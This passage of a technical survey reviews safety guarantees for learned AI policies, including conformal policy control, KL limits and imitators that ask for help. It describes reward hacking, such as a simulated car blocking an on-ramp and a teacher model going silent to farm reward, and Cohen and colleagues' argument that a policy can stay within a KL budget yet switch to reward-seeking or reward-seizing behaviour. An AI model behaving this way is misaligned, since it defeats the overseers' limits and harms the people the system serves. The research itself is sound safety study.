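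*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a guarantee for a fixed list of m settings without relying on stability. The excess over the tolerance is proportional to √(log m / n), where n is the number of records. Leaving out the constant, 100 settings and 1,000 records give an excess of 0.07, which is larger than a 5% tolerance. Ten times as many settings raise it only to 0.08, while ten times as many records lower it to 0.02, so having few records weakens the guarantee much more than having many settings.

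### The experiments

Prinster and colleagues ran one experiment on medical question answering. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into single claims, and they then removed every claim below a confidence threshold. They measured harm as the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the claim with the highest confidence is false and two with lower confidence are true, a strict threshold leaves only the false one. At 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the search from the safe end kept the share of false claims at or below the tolerance. It also retained at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more.

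That result supports the search order, but the experiment did not include an optimised policy or a cap on a likelihood ratio. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the measured rate leaves out any errors it missed.

The other experiments did use the cap. In one, a program learned to predict the movement of a robot arm, the noise of an aircraft wing section, and people's use of medical care. It chose which records to learn from next, favouring those for which its predictions were least certain. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible and set the tolerance at 0.2. The capped program stayed within the tolerance while its predictions improved, and in some cases it predicted better than the uncapped one. Part of that gain may come from the experiment's design, since infeasible records had noisier labels. The tolerance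 could hardly have been much stricter, because the program began with 48 records and used only a fifth of them to set β. With 10 equally weighted records, the imaginary case alone puts the estimate at 9%.

For sequence design, Prinster and colleagues used an artificial task that imitates the search for better proteins. A small language model proposed strings of 32 symbols, and some pairs of neighbouring symbols made a string infeasible. The researchers improved the model over 20 rounds with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They chose this method because earlier work had found that it produced many infeasible sequences. Without a cap, the share of infeasible outputs quickly passed 80%. The cap kept the share within the tolerance. Tolerances above 0.6 did best, slightly ahead of no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

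A further test compared the cap with a standard method for constrained optimisation on a two-dimensional artificial problem with a tolerance of 0.4. The standard method broke the constraint more than 40% of the time at each of three randomness settings. Adding the cap brought violations well below 40%, with similar or better results.

These experiments show that the procedure can meet a declared target, and that a limit need not reduce performance when failures waste effort. They provide little evidence about strict tolerances. An infeasible string wastes one trial, so a failure rate of 60% can be sensible there, but no hospital would accept that rate for opioid doses.

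Strict tolerances require far more records. If the capped policy makes some action 20 times as likely, the imaginary case counts as much as 20 ordinary records. With a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 20,000 records even if none showed harm. It would also need enough records of the actions that doctors rarely take.

### Estimated weights, averages and shifting cases

The theorem assumes exact weights, which nobody can calculate after several rounds of improvement. Each round's policy depends on the records from earlier rounds, so calculating an exact weight means summing over every order in which the records could have come. Twenty records have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past records as draws from one mixture of the past policies. They estimate the imaginary case's weight as the largest in a sample of proposed actions, but the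 sample can miss a rare action with a larger weight. The only evidence for this approximate version, which is the one people would actually use, is therefore experimental.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose the tolerance is 2%, and 10% of the babies are premature. A policy that harms 0.5% of the full-term babies and 15.5% of the premature ones meets the tolerance exactly. Doctors would want to know about the 15.5%, but they couldn't learn it from the guarantee. A separate limit for premature babies would be based on only a tenth of the records.

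The guarantee also averages over the records the team might have collected. A hospital has only one set, and if that set contains unusually little harm, β will be too high. Prinster and colleagues contrast this guarantee with that of Seldonian algorithms, which build on the high-confidence test by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. Those algorithms satisfy a constraint with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This protects better against unlucky records but makes the algorithms more conservative. Like the test, they can only accept or reject a policy, whereas conformal policy control can make somebody else's unsafe policy usable by capping it.

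Like the simple ceiling, the guarantee holds only while the mix of cases stays the same. If premature babies become 20% of the admissions, the same policy harms 3.5% of babies, although its behaviour towards each kind of baby hasn't changed. Prinster and colleagues suggest using statistical tests to detect such shifts and recalculating β when they occur, but the hospital will then have few records of the new mix to use.

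### No step for a reviewer

Conformal policy control never sends an action to a person for review. If the records can't support any departure, the system follows the reference. Otherwise it draws actions until one passes, then takes it. Other recent methods for safe learning also fall back on a safer policy. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let a system explore optimistically and return to a conservative policy when a pessimistic forecast requires it. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) have the system switch to a learned safe policy when the predicted safety of the usual one is too uncertain. They call their guarantee soft because it limits the long-run rate of misjudged uncertainty but doesn't rule out a violation.

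This is a reasonable design if the fallback is good enough and decisions come too fast for a person to review. However, a doctor never learns which unusual actions the system considered. A hospital could use rejections as a review trigger, but in the three-action example at β = 5 the system rejects 75% of its draws, so reviewers would have too much to read. The theorem covers only what the capped policy does, so if a reviewer approved rejected actions, the total harm would depend on that reviewer's judgement.

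### Limits on the worst episodes

A limit on average cost can also allow rare disasters. Suppose a robot's average cost per episode must not exceed 25. If 99 episodes cost 10 each and one costs 1,000, the average is 19.9 and the robot is within its limit. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the whole distribution of costs instead.

The user writes the reference as a distribution of outcomes. Chemingui and colleagues divide each episode's cost by the budget and count anything above the budget as 1. The user specifies what share of episodes should have zero cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the remaining costs should spread between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm compares recent episodes with this distribution using a *Stein discrepancy*, which can be computed from only samples of the new policy and a formula for the reference. It adds a multiple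 of the discrepancy to the reference's own risk. If the total is within the risk budget, the next update increases reward. Otherwise, it reduces cost and ignores reward.

SteinGate was tested in simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25, against one method that limits average cost and another that models extreme costs directly. On a task where a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, the method that limits the average kept 26% of late-training episodes within the budget, the one that models extremes kept 99.7%, and SteinGate kept 99.8%. In those episodes, SteinGate earned almost four times as much reward as the method that models extremes, but only a little over half as much as the method that limits the average. On a task where the car drove in circles, it earned only about 8% less than the method that limits the average.

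The rule for costs above the budget weakens the claim to handle catastrophes. An episode that costs 26 and one that costs 1,000 both count as 1, so the limit controls how often the robot exceeds the budget but not by how much. The proof also requires a large enough multiplier on the discrepancy, and the required multiplier grows with the size of each policy update and without limit as the discrepancy approaches zero. SteinGate measures costs after they occur, which works in a simulator. A hospital would need to know the distribution of harm before treating anyone, and conformal policy control comes closer to that because it estimates harm from existing records.

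### Harm to a particular person

Both of these limits can miss harm that moves from one person to another. Suppose the doctors' policy harms 1 baby in 100, and the new policy also harms 1 in 100, but a different baby. The rate of harm is the same, yet the new policy has injured a baby who would have been fine under the doctors' policy.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines an action as harmful to a person if it leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would have for the same person. A policy-relative version of the definition instead compares the action with what a reference policy would have done in that person's situation. In the paper's introductory example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but it is worse for the patient than medication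 in half of the cases. Surgery only the first time gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm.

The method estimates the probability that a treatment makes a patient worse off, multiplies it by a penalty, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome before training. This probability is hard to estimate because nobody sees the same patient's outcome under both treatments. Records can show that one treatment does better on average, but how many people it makes worse off depends on how closely each person's two outcomes are correlated.

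Suppose a new treatment scores one point better on average, and the scores under each treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Li and colleagues' formula then gives these rates of harm:

| Assumed correlation | Patients worse off with the new treatment |
|---|---|
| −1 | 40% |
| 0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

The records would look the same in every row, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. A limit on individual harm therefore always includes an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

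The data covered 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with monthly measurements over five years. A policy trained only for good outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 27%. A harm-aware policy, with a penalty of 5 and a correlation of 0.5, scored 5.09, with an estimated harm rate of 11%. Its harm rate was 8% at a correlation of 0 and 11% at a correlation of 1. The recorded treatment scored 3.35, with an estimated harm rate of 38%.

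This reassuring result is a weak test of how much the assumed correlation matters. The estimated harm of the other policies is identical at every assumed correlation, although the formula would normally give a different figure for each, so the assumption seems to have changed the training but not the evaluation. The definition also counts any worse outcome as harm, however slight. Li and colleagues offer a second measure that adds up the size of the losses, which would suit a hospital better if most of the harm were minor, but it depends on the same unknown correlation.

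## When the reference is itself learned, and when to ask for help

The guarantees so far compare a system with a reference whose probabilities the designer knows, and conformal policy control also assumes that the reference is safe. When a developer trains a language model on human ratings, the reference is usually an earlier language model that learned to predict what people write. Even if those people are trustworthy, the new model can stay close to the earlier one and still behave very differently from them.

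### Close to the model, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. Suppose a hospital's doctors never give a certain dangerous dose, but a model trained on their records assigns it a probability of 1 in 200. The KL divergence of the doctors from the model is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the model looks almost perfect. An optimised policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but gives the dangerous dose to one baby in 200 and has infinite divergence from the doctors.

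The two directions differ because training penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something the doctors did, but very little for leaving some probability on things they never did. A safety limit depends on that leftover probability.

Better training would not remove it, because some of it is justified. After 198 decisions without the dangerous dose, nobody can be sure that the doctors would never give it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events not yet seen, puts the chance at 1 in 200. After a million such decisions the estimate is about one in a million, and a policy that always gave the dose would use 13.8 nats instead of 5.3. More records therefore help, though slowly, as long as the new case resembles the old ones.

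### A switch that no record can rule out

In unfamiliar situations the records help much less. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that could predict the people's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length. It then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts, and the imitator's forecast is the weighted average. The argument has five steps:

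1. Take any program that predicts the doctors well and add a clause: after a certain event, stop imitating the doctors and do whatever earns the most reward. The event must be one that has never happened, such as the ward's first power cut.
2. The clause makes the program longer. If it adds 20 bits, the altered program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until the power fails, both programs make identical predictions, so no record can favour one over the other.
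4. Every program has an altered version like this. When the power fails, the altered versions together still hold about a millionth of the total weight, so the imitator gives reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability.
5. An optimised policy that switches to this behaviour therefore uses at most ln(2²⁰), or 13.9 nats. It pays only once, however long it continues, because the altered programs also predict everything it does next.

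Before the power cut, the policy can simply imitate the reference, which uses none of its budget.

The measured departure from the reference is small only if the event and the new behaviour are both simple, meaning that a short program can describe them. Cohen and colleagues argue that seeking the most reward is simple because a short program can search for the plan with the highest total reward, even if that plan is complicated. They are most concerned about plans in which a system takes control of its own reward signal.

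The length of the clause is unstated and could be much more than 20 bits. At 300 bits, the switch would use up to 208 nats, far more than a budget of 10 or 20. But if a developer allows 0.04 nats per token and lets the unused part accumulate, 208 nats would be available after the policy had imitated the reference for 5,200 tokens.

The number of records doesn't appear in the bound. More records only rule out events that have already happened, and simple new events keep occurring. "The ten-millionth patient" takes a few words to describe, and no hospital that has treated fewer patients has a record of it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

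Total variation distance would still be a worse limit than KL divergence. Under it, an optimised policy raises the probability of only the top-scoring actions, because any probability added to the second-best action could go to the best one instead, at the same distance and for a higher score. But KL divergence's advantage of forbidding whatever the reference never does matters little here, because an open-minded imitator hardly ever gives an action exactly zero probability.

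### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using Mixtral's base model as both the student and the teacher's reference. After each reply from the student, a small sentiment model scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

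Teachers rewarded for cheerful students drifted towards saying nothing. If the student says nothing back, the sentiment model scores the empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so a silent teacher can collect many of these scores before the episode ends. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, and the teacher wasn't always silent, but it still used almost the whole budget moving towards silence.

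GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained base model better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat one in 82.3%, so it rated the teaching worse at the larger budget. These figures reflect one language model's preferences, and nobody measured whether a student learned anything.

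When the researchers doubled the episode length without raising the budget, the average divergence per token halved. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

A 10-nat budget allows behaviour that occurs in as few as one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in those conversations keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence even that often. If they are right, the AI teacher was more than 10 nats from the people while staying within 10 nats of the model trained on their conversations. This is the same gap as in the two-action example, though Cohen and colleagues inferred it from plausibility and did not count conversations.

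The experiment supports the claim that a policy can depart slightly from a learned reference at first to push it into a simple pattern that people rarely show. It doesn't confirm that the highest-scoring behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction doesn't realistically describe any actual learning system, though they treat it as a model of very careful, open-minded reasoning.

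### An imitator that asks

One remedy is to change the reference. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that acts only as far as all plausible models of the person it imitates agree, and otherwise asks that person what to do. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that it asks.

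Suppose, with invented numbers, that three models of the doctors remain after training:

| | 1 μg/kg/h | 2 μg/kg/h | 5 μg/kg/h | Asks a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, weight 70% | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model B, weight 29% | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Model C, weight 1% | 20% | 70% | 10% | |
| Ordinary imitator (weighted average) | 57% | 42% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Pessimistic, if A and B are plausible | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
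| Pessimistic, if all three are plausible | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier models. Lowering α from 5% to 0.5% adds Model C to the plausible models and makes the imitator ask for help four times as often.

If the true description of the doctors is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the doctors do, so it can't take an action by itself that they never take. If the plausible models disagree about what the doctors would do after the ward's first power cut, the lowest probabilities fall and the imitator asks for help. The same bound on the imitator's probabilities also repairs the KL limit, since a policy within 10 nats of this imitator is also within 10 nats of the doctors. The policy must be free to decline to act, because when the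 imitator often asks for help, there may be no set of action probabilities that add up to one and stay within 10 nats of it.

The true model always stays among the plausible models with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that asking becomes rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, A the number of possible actions, and the sum runs over all time, then

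expected sum of θ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum of the cubes of θ, the probability of asking, is finite, θ must shrink towards zero but need not reach it. For example, an imitator would satisfy the bound if θ fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions. It would have asked about 2,000 questions by its millionth decision and would never stop asking.

The bound is too loose for planning a rota. For four doses and the values of w and α above, the right side is about 10²⁰, so the imitator could ask about every one of its first 10²⁰ decisions without exceeding it. In a toy example from the same paper, a simulated travel agent chose restaurant features for three clients, who quit on clear evidence that the choices didn't match their tastes. The imitator began with 531,441 possible models of the agent. The bound for this example is above 10⁵⁰, but over 20 runs of 32,768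 steps, the imitator asked 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client ever quit.

A further theorem limits how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would be unlikely with the person acting throughout. The limit applies to harm of any size, but it tightens slowly as the event becomes less likely under the person. If the event's probability under the person falls from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, the limit falls about tenfold at most.

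All of this requires the true description of the person to be on the imitator's list of models. The travel example was built to meet this condition. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say it is unrealistic in many settings, since a computer model of a person always differs somewhat from the person. They also give no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs to choose α.

The imitator also takes far too much computation to use with anything like a language model. When Cohen and colleagues presented the KL results at a conference in July 2025, they still described this remedy as theoretical. They suggested that several separately trained models might replace the list of plausible ones, but were reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

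### Later versions

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a rule that can run on existing models. The user assumes that some number s of the models in a group are safe. The rule draws an output from a randomly chosen model in the group and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign it, divided by the average over the whole group. After a fixed number of rejections, it abstains.

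Suppose three of five models are safe. If the two compromised models often produce a harmful output and the other three never do, the average of the three lowest probabilities is zero and the rule never accepts the output. If four models give an output a probability of 10% and one gives it zero, the rule accepts it 83% of the time, whereas the pessimistic imitator would have rejected it because of the single zero. The weak point is the assumption about s. Models that learned from similar data can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is poor evidence of safety.

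A hospital could send the cases where the rule abstains to a doctor. The follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), makes abstention rarer, so fewer cases would reach the doctor. In one version, after the last rejection, a coin toss decides whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs. The extra answers this produces come from cases where the models disagreed, which are the ones a reviewer should see.

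*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that maximises reward without imitation. One or more trusted mentors, either people or AI policies, can take over from it. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. An agent that already expects high rewards therefore has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor acts instead whenever the agent predicts a value of −1 or below for its best plan. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this.

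The agent's model gives some weight to every computable environment, including those in which everything goes wrong after some new event. No record can rule these out. This uncertainty created the loophole in the KL limit, but here it makes the agent cautious. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to trigger a given simple event, so only a mentor can trigger it first. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event, and their bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L.

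Mentors also take over at random times to show the agent strategies it might have missed. The proofs use a schedule that makes these periods gradually rarer. Under this schedule, if the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion. The agent is impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it can't be the first to achieve something its mentors could not.

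### When a few questions are enough

These designs recognise a new situation by weighing rival models of the world or of a person. A system can instead measure how far the present case is from cases where it has already asked for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work. In its model, each decision carries some chance of an irreparable error. The agent can ask to see a mentor's choice but never learns the risks, and it aims to get through all the decisions nearly as safely as the mentor would.

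The first result is that this is impossible in general if the agent asks for help with a shrinking share of cases. Suppose each patient is described by a single number between 0 and 1, and there are two treatments. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one treatment is safe and the other carries a small risk, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Which treatment is safe varies from section to section without any pattern.

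An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million cases learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it picks the wrong treatment about 450,000 times. Each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 1 in 77,000, compared with 100% for the mentor. Asking one question in each section would solve this example, but that plan would also fail in a longer run with finer sections.

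Neighbouring patients in this example have similar risks, so similarity alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that catastrophe is avoidable under two assumptions together:

- *Local generalisation*: copying the mentor's choice from a similar case adds a risk at most proportional to the distance between the cases.
- *Learnability*: the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. "Use the second treatment above some cut-off" belongs to such a family, provided the cases don't cluster too tightly. A rule that can flip in every one of an unlimited number of sections does not.

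The algorithm estimates the mentor's rule and improves its estimate by asking the mentor in a small, random share of cases. It also asks whenever it has not seen the mentor make the same choice in a similar case. The random questions keep wrong guesses few, and the similarity check keeps each one nearly harmless. As the number of cases grows, both the share of cases in which it asks and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's go to zero.

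An agent that avoids catastrophe but achieves nothing else is not much use. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that, under similar assumptions, an algorithm of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This holds even when a single bad action can trap the agent in a poor situation forever.

The catch is the number of features that describe a case. Leaving out constants, the bound on questions for T cases and n features is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)):

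| Features | Questions in a million cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |

The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks at the same slow rate. Even with only ten features, which would describe a newborn in intensive care crudely, the proof allows the agent to ask for help in half of all cases. This is partly because the agent starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing records could improve the bounds significantly, and a hospital would have such records.

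The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a case is. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. But if the risk jumped above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as alike, and the agent wouldn't ask for help. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that detecting unfamiliar cases reliably is still a major open problem.

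In all these proofs, the mentor answers every question immediately and the mentor's choices define what counts as safe, so the agent inherits any mistakes the mentor makes. Experiments are needed to measure how well real reviewers answer.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that can't ask for help. It can follow a policy that works well in familiar cases or do nothing, and it experiments only where it can guarantee that an error wouldn't be catastrophic. If every case is far from familiar ones, the agent can't learn safely, and Liaw and Plaut prove that it can't avoid falling steadily behind the best policy. The approach also requires that doing nothing is safe, as it is when recommending films but not when caring for a baby in pain.

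## Training experiments with and without a limit

The proofs so far cover only worst cases. To find out what happens in practice, researchers build tasks where they know the true reward, train the system without it, and measure it afterwards.

### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the smaller reward models kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

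"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. When several candidates were drawn and the one that a proxy reward model scored highest was kept, the gain in true reward closely followed d × (a − b × d). With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, it followed d × (a − b × ln d). The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and true reward falls more gently with a larger proxy. If the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 5 nats, true reward returns to its starting level at 20 nats under the first formula and at about 37 under the second.

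Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tried a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, so it worked much like stopping training early. On this evidence, a KL limit sets how far along the curve the model goes, but a designer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know where it peaks.

### A bound on true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the reference policy the *base policy*. It defines a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

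In the traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised the proxy, a self-driving car stopped permanently on the on-ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars. Average speed went up, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car had endless commutes.

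The definition allows the proxy to be as wrong as it likes in situations that the base policy never reaches. It can still support a guarantee, because the guarantee charges for going there:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The last symbol is the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the likelihood ratio averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically.

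The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part that doesn't. Under the base policy, the unrelated part averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the unrelated part can add at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy reward, and any gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

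Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same gain requires a χ² of 9, the penalty is 1.8 and the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may fall. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a worse proxy doesn't give a better guarantee, despite the factor 1/r. The highest possible bound is 0.5 × √χ² when r is 0.8, and only 0.27 × √χ² when r is 0.5.

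The bound has three practical limits. First, it holds only if the new policy never enters a situation that the base policy never enters. Second, it requires knowing r, which is hard for a score written by hand. For a proxy learned from ratings, Laidlaw and colleagues show that a mean squared error of 10% of the true reward's variance guarantees an r of at least 0.9. Third, they construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In those cases, maximising the bound protects against reward hacking but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

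The choice of χ² over KL divergence matters most for rare actions. In the fentanyl example, the quantilizer and the policy that gives 5 μg/kg/h to 56% of the babies have similar KL divergences from the doctors (1.6 and 2.3 nats), but their χ² divergences are about 4 and 62. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of an action and the doctors', which rises slowly even as the action becomes hundreds of times more likely. χ² uses the ratio itself. Capping the ratio at β keeps χ² at or below β − 1.

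### Situations instead of actions

The likelihood ratios in this bound compare *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action, with later time counting for less. Developers usually limit only the change in actions, but such a limit can miss most of the damage over a long series of decisions.

Suppose a system makes 100 decisions about a patient, and at each one it may take a step that can't be undone. Doctors take that step 1% of the time and the system takes it 2% of the time. Although the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats per decision, by the end the doctors have taken the step with 63% of patients and the system with 87%. With 1,000 decisions and chances of 0.1% and 0.2%, the final percentages are almost the same, but the divergence per decision is ten times smaller.

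Laidlaw and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that almost no limit on average action divergence can guarantee an improvement. For any divergence measure and penalty strength, there is a task in which the penalised score rises while the true reward falls below the base policy's. Their proof averages the divergence over time, so the average can shrink towards zero. In the patient example, the total divergence over the whole course is about 0.17 nats in both cases, so Cohen and colleagues' advice to count the total budget would help here too.

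For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, limits on actions and on occupancy are identical, because nothing the model does changes the next prompt. They differ when a model works over many turns or uses tools.

Occupancy is harder to measure because no formula gives it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancies, and they subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the proxy reward. They have to keep running the base policy for comparison, which is easy in a simulator.

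### Five environments

The experiments used the traffic simulator and four other environments. In a simulated epidemic, the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. In glucose control, the system gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward there measures risk to health, while the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. A chatbot environment uses a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. In the fourth, a toy grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and every tomato appears watered when the robot stands on one particular square.

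The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Each limit column shows the best result among several versions of the limit.

| Environment | No limit | Base policy | Limit on actions | Limit on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
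| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tried |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a limit, training on the proxy did worse than the base policy every time, and eight times worse in glucose control. Limits on actions prevented this loss in glucose control but gave no improvement over the base policy, with scores of −73.4 for a KL penalty and −74.8 for χ². A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each dose and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The occupancy limit achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward in glucose control, but only about a fifth in the epidemic.

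The evidence for χ² is weaker than the evidence for occupancy. KL divergence gave the best result in the epidemic experiment, and χ² and KL were close in glucose control. For the chatbot, χ² had a slightly higher median (16.94 against 16.81) and a clearer advantage in reliability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the chatbots limited by χ² to the base model in 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run, but in one run with the KL penalty it preferred the trained chatbot in only 12%.

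The base policies were decent. They imitated a standard insulin controller, a model of human driving, and strategies that governments had used in the pandemic. The tomato robot's base policy was trained on the true reward but made a random move one time in ten. The quality of these base policies may help explain how a limited policy beat one trained directly on the true reward.

### Who chooses the strength?

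Every limit in the table has the strength that gave the highest true reward. A real designer would have to choose without that information, and the choice matters a great deal. For the best kind of limit in glucose control, Laidlaw and colleagues report these results, in thousands:

| Strength of the limit | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −164.0 |
| 0.001 | −127.0 |
| 0.0025 | −93.3 |
| 0.005 | −55.2 |
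| 0.01 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | −113.3 |

Three of the seven settings beat the base policy's −72.6. In traffic, results worsened more abruptly when the limit was weakened. The same kind of limit gave −1.15 at its best strength and −54.4 at a quarter of that strength, almost as bad as no limit.

The strictest glucose setting gave the most worrying result. The theorem recommends a strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, and that standard deviation was 0.05. A strength of 0.05 is therefore strict enough for any r, so a perfectly trained policy could not have done worse than the base policy. The actual policy did much worse, probably because the training only estimates the divergence and optimises imperfectly. In conformal policy control, the strictest setting is the reference policy itself, whereas a strict training penalty still produces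 a new policy that someone has to test.

χ² gave the designer more room for error with the chatbot, where five of nine strengths beat the base model, compared with two of nine for KL divergence. But a designer would still need some measurements of the true outcome to tell a good setting from a bad one. In a simulator these cost little. In a hospital they would come from patients treated by policies that might be worse than the doctors.

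### When the reference is weak

A limit also keeps a system close to the reference on tasks the reference does badly. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to draw the right number of objects, which the original model did 28% of the time. After the same amount of training, accuracy was 41% with a KL penalty weighted at 0.04, 56% with a weight of 0.01, and 77% with no penalty. On a test with ten objects, one more than in any training example, the original model was right 1% of the time. The trained models were right 9% of the time with the 0.04 weight, 27% with the 0.01 weight, and 28% with no penalty.

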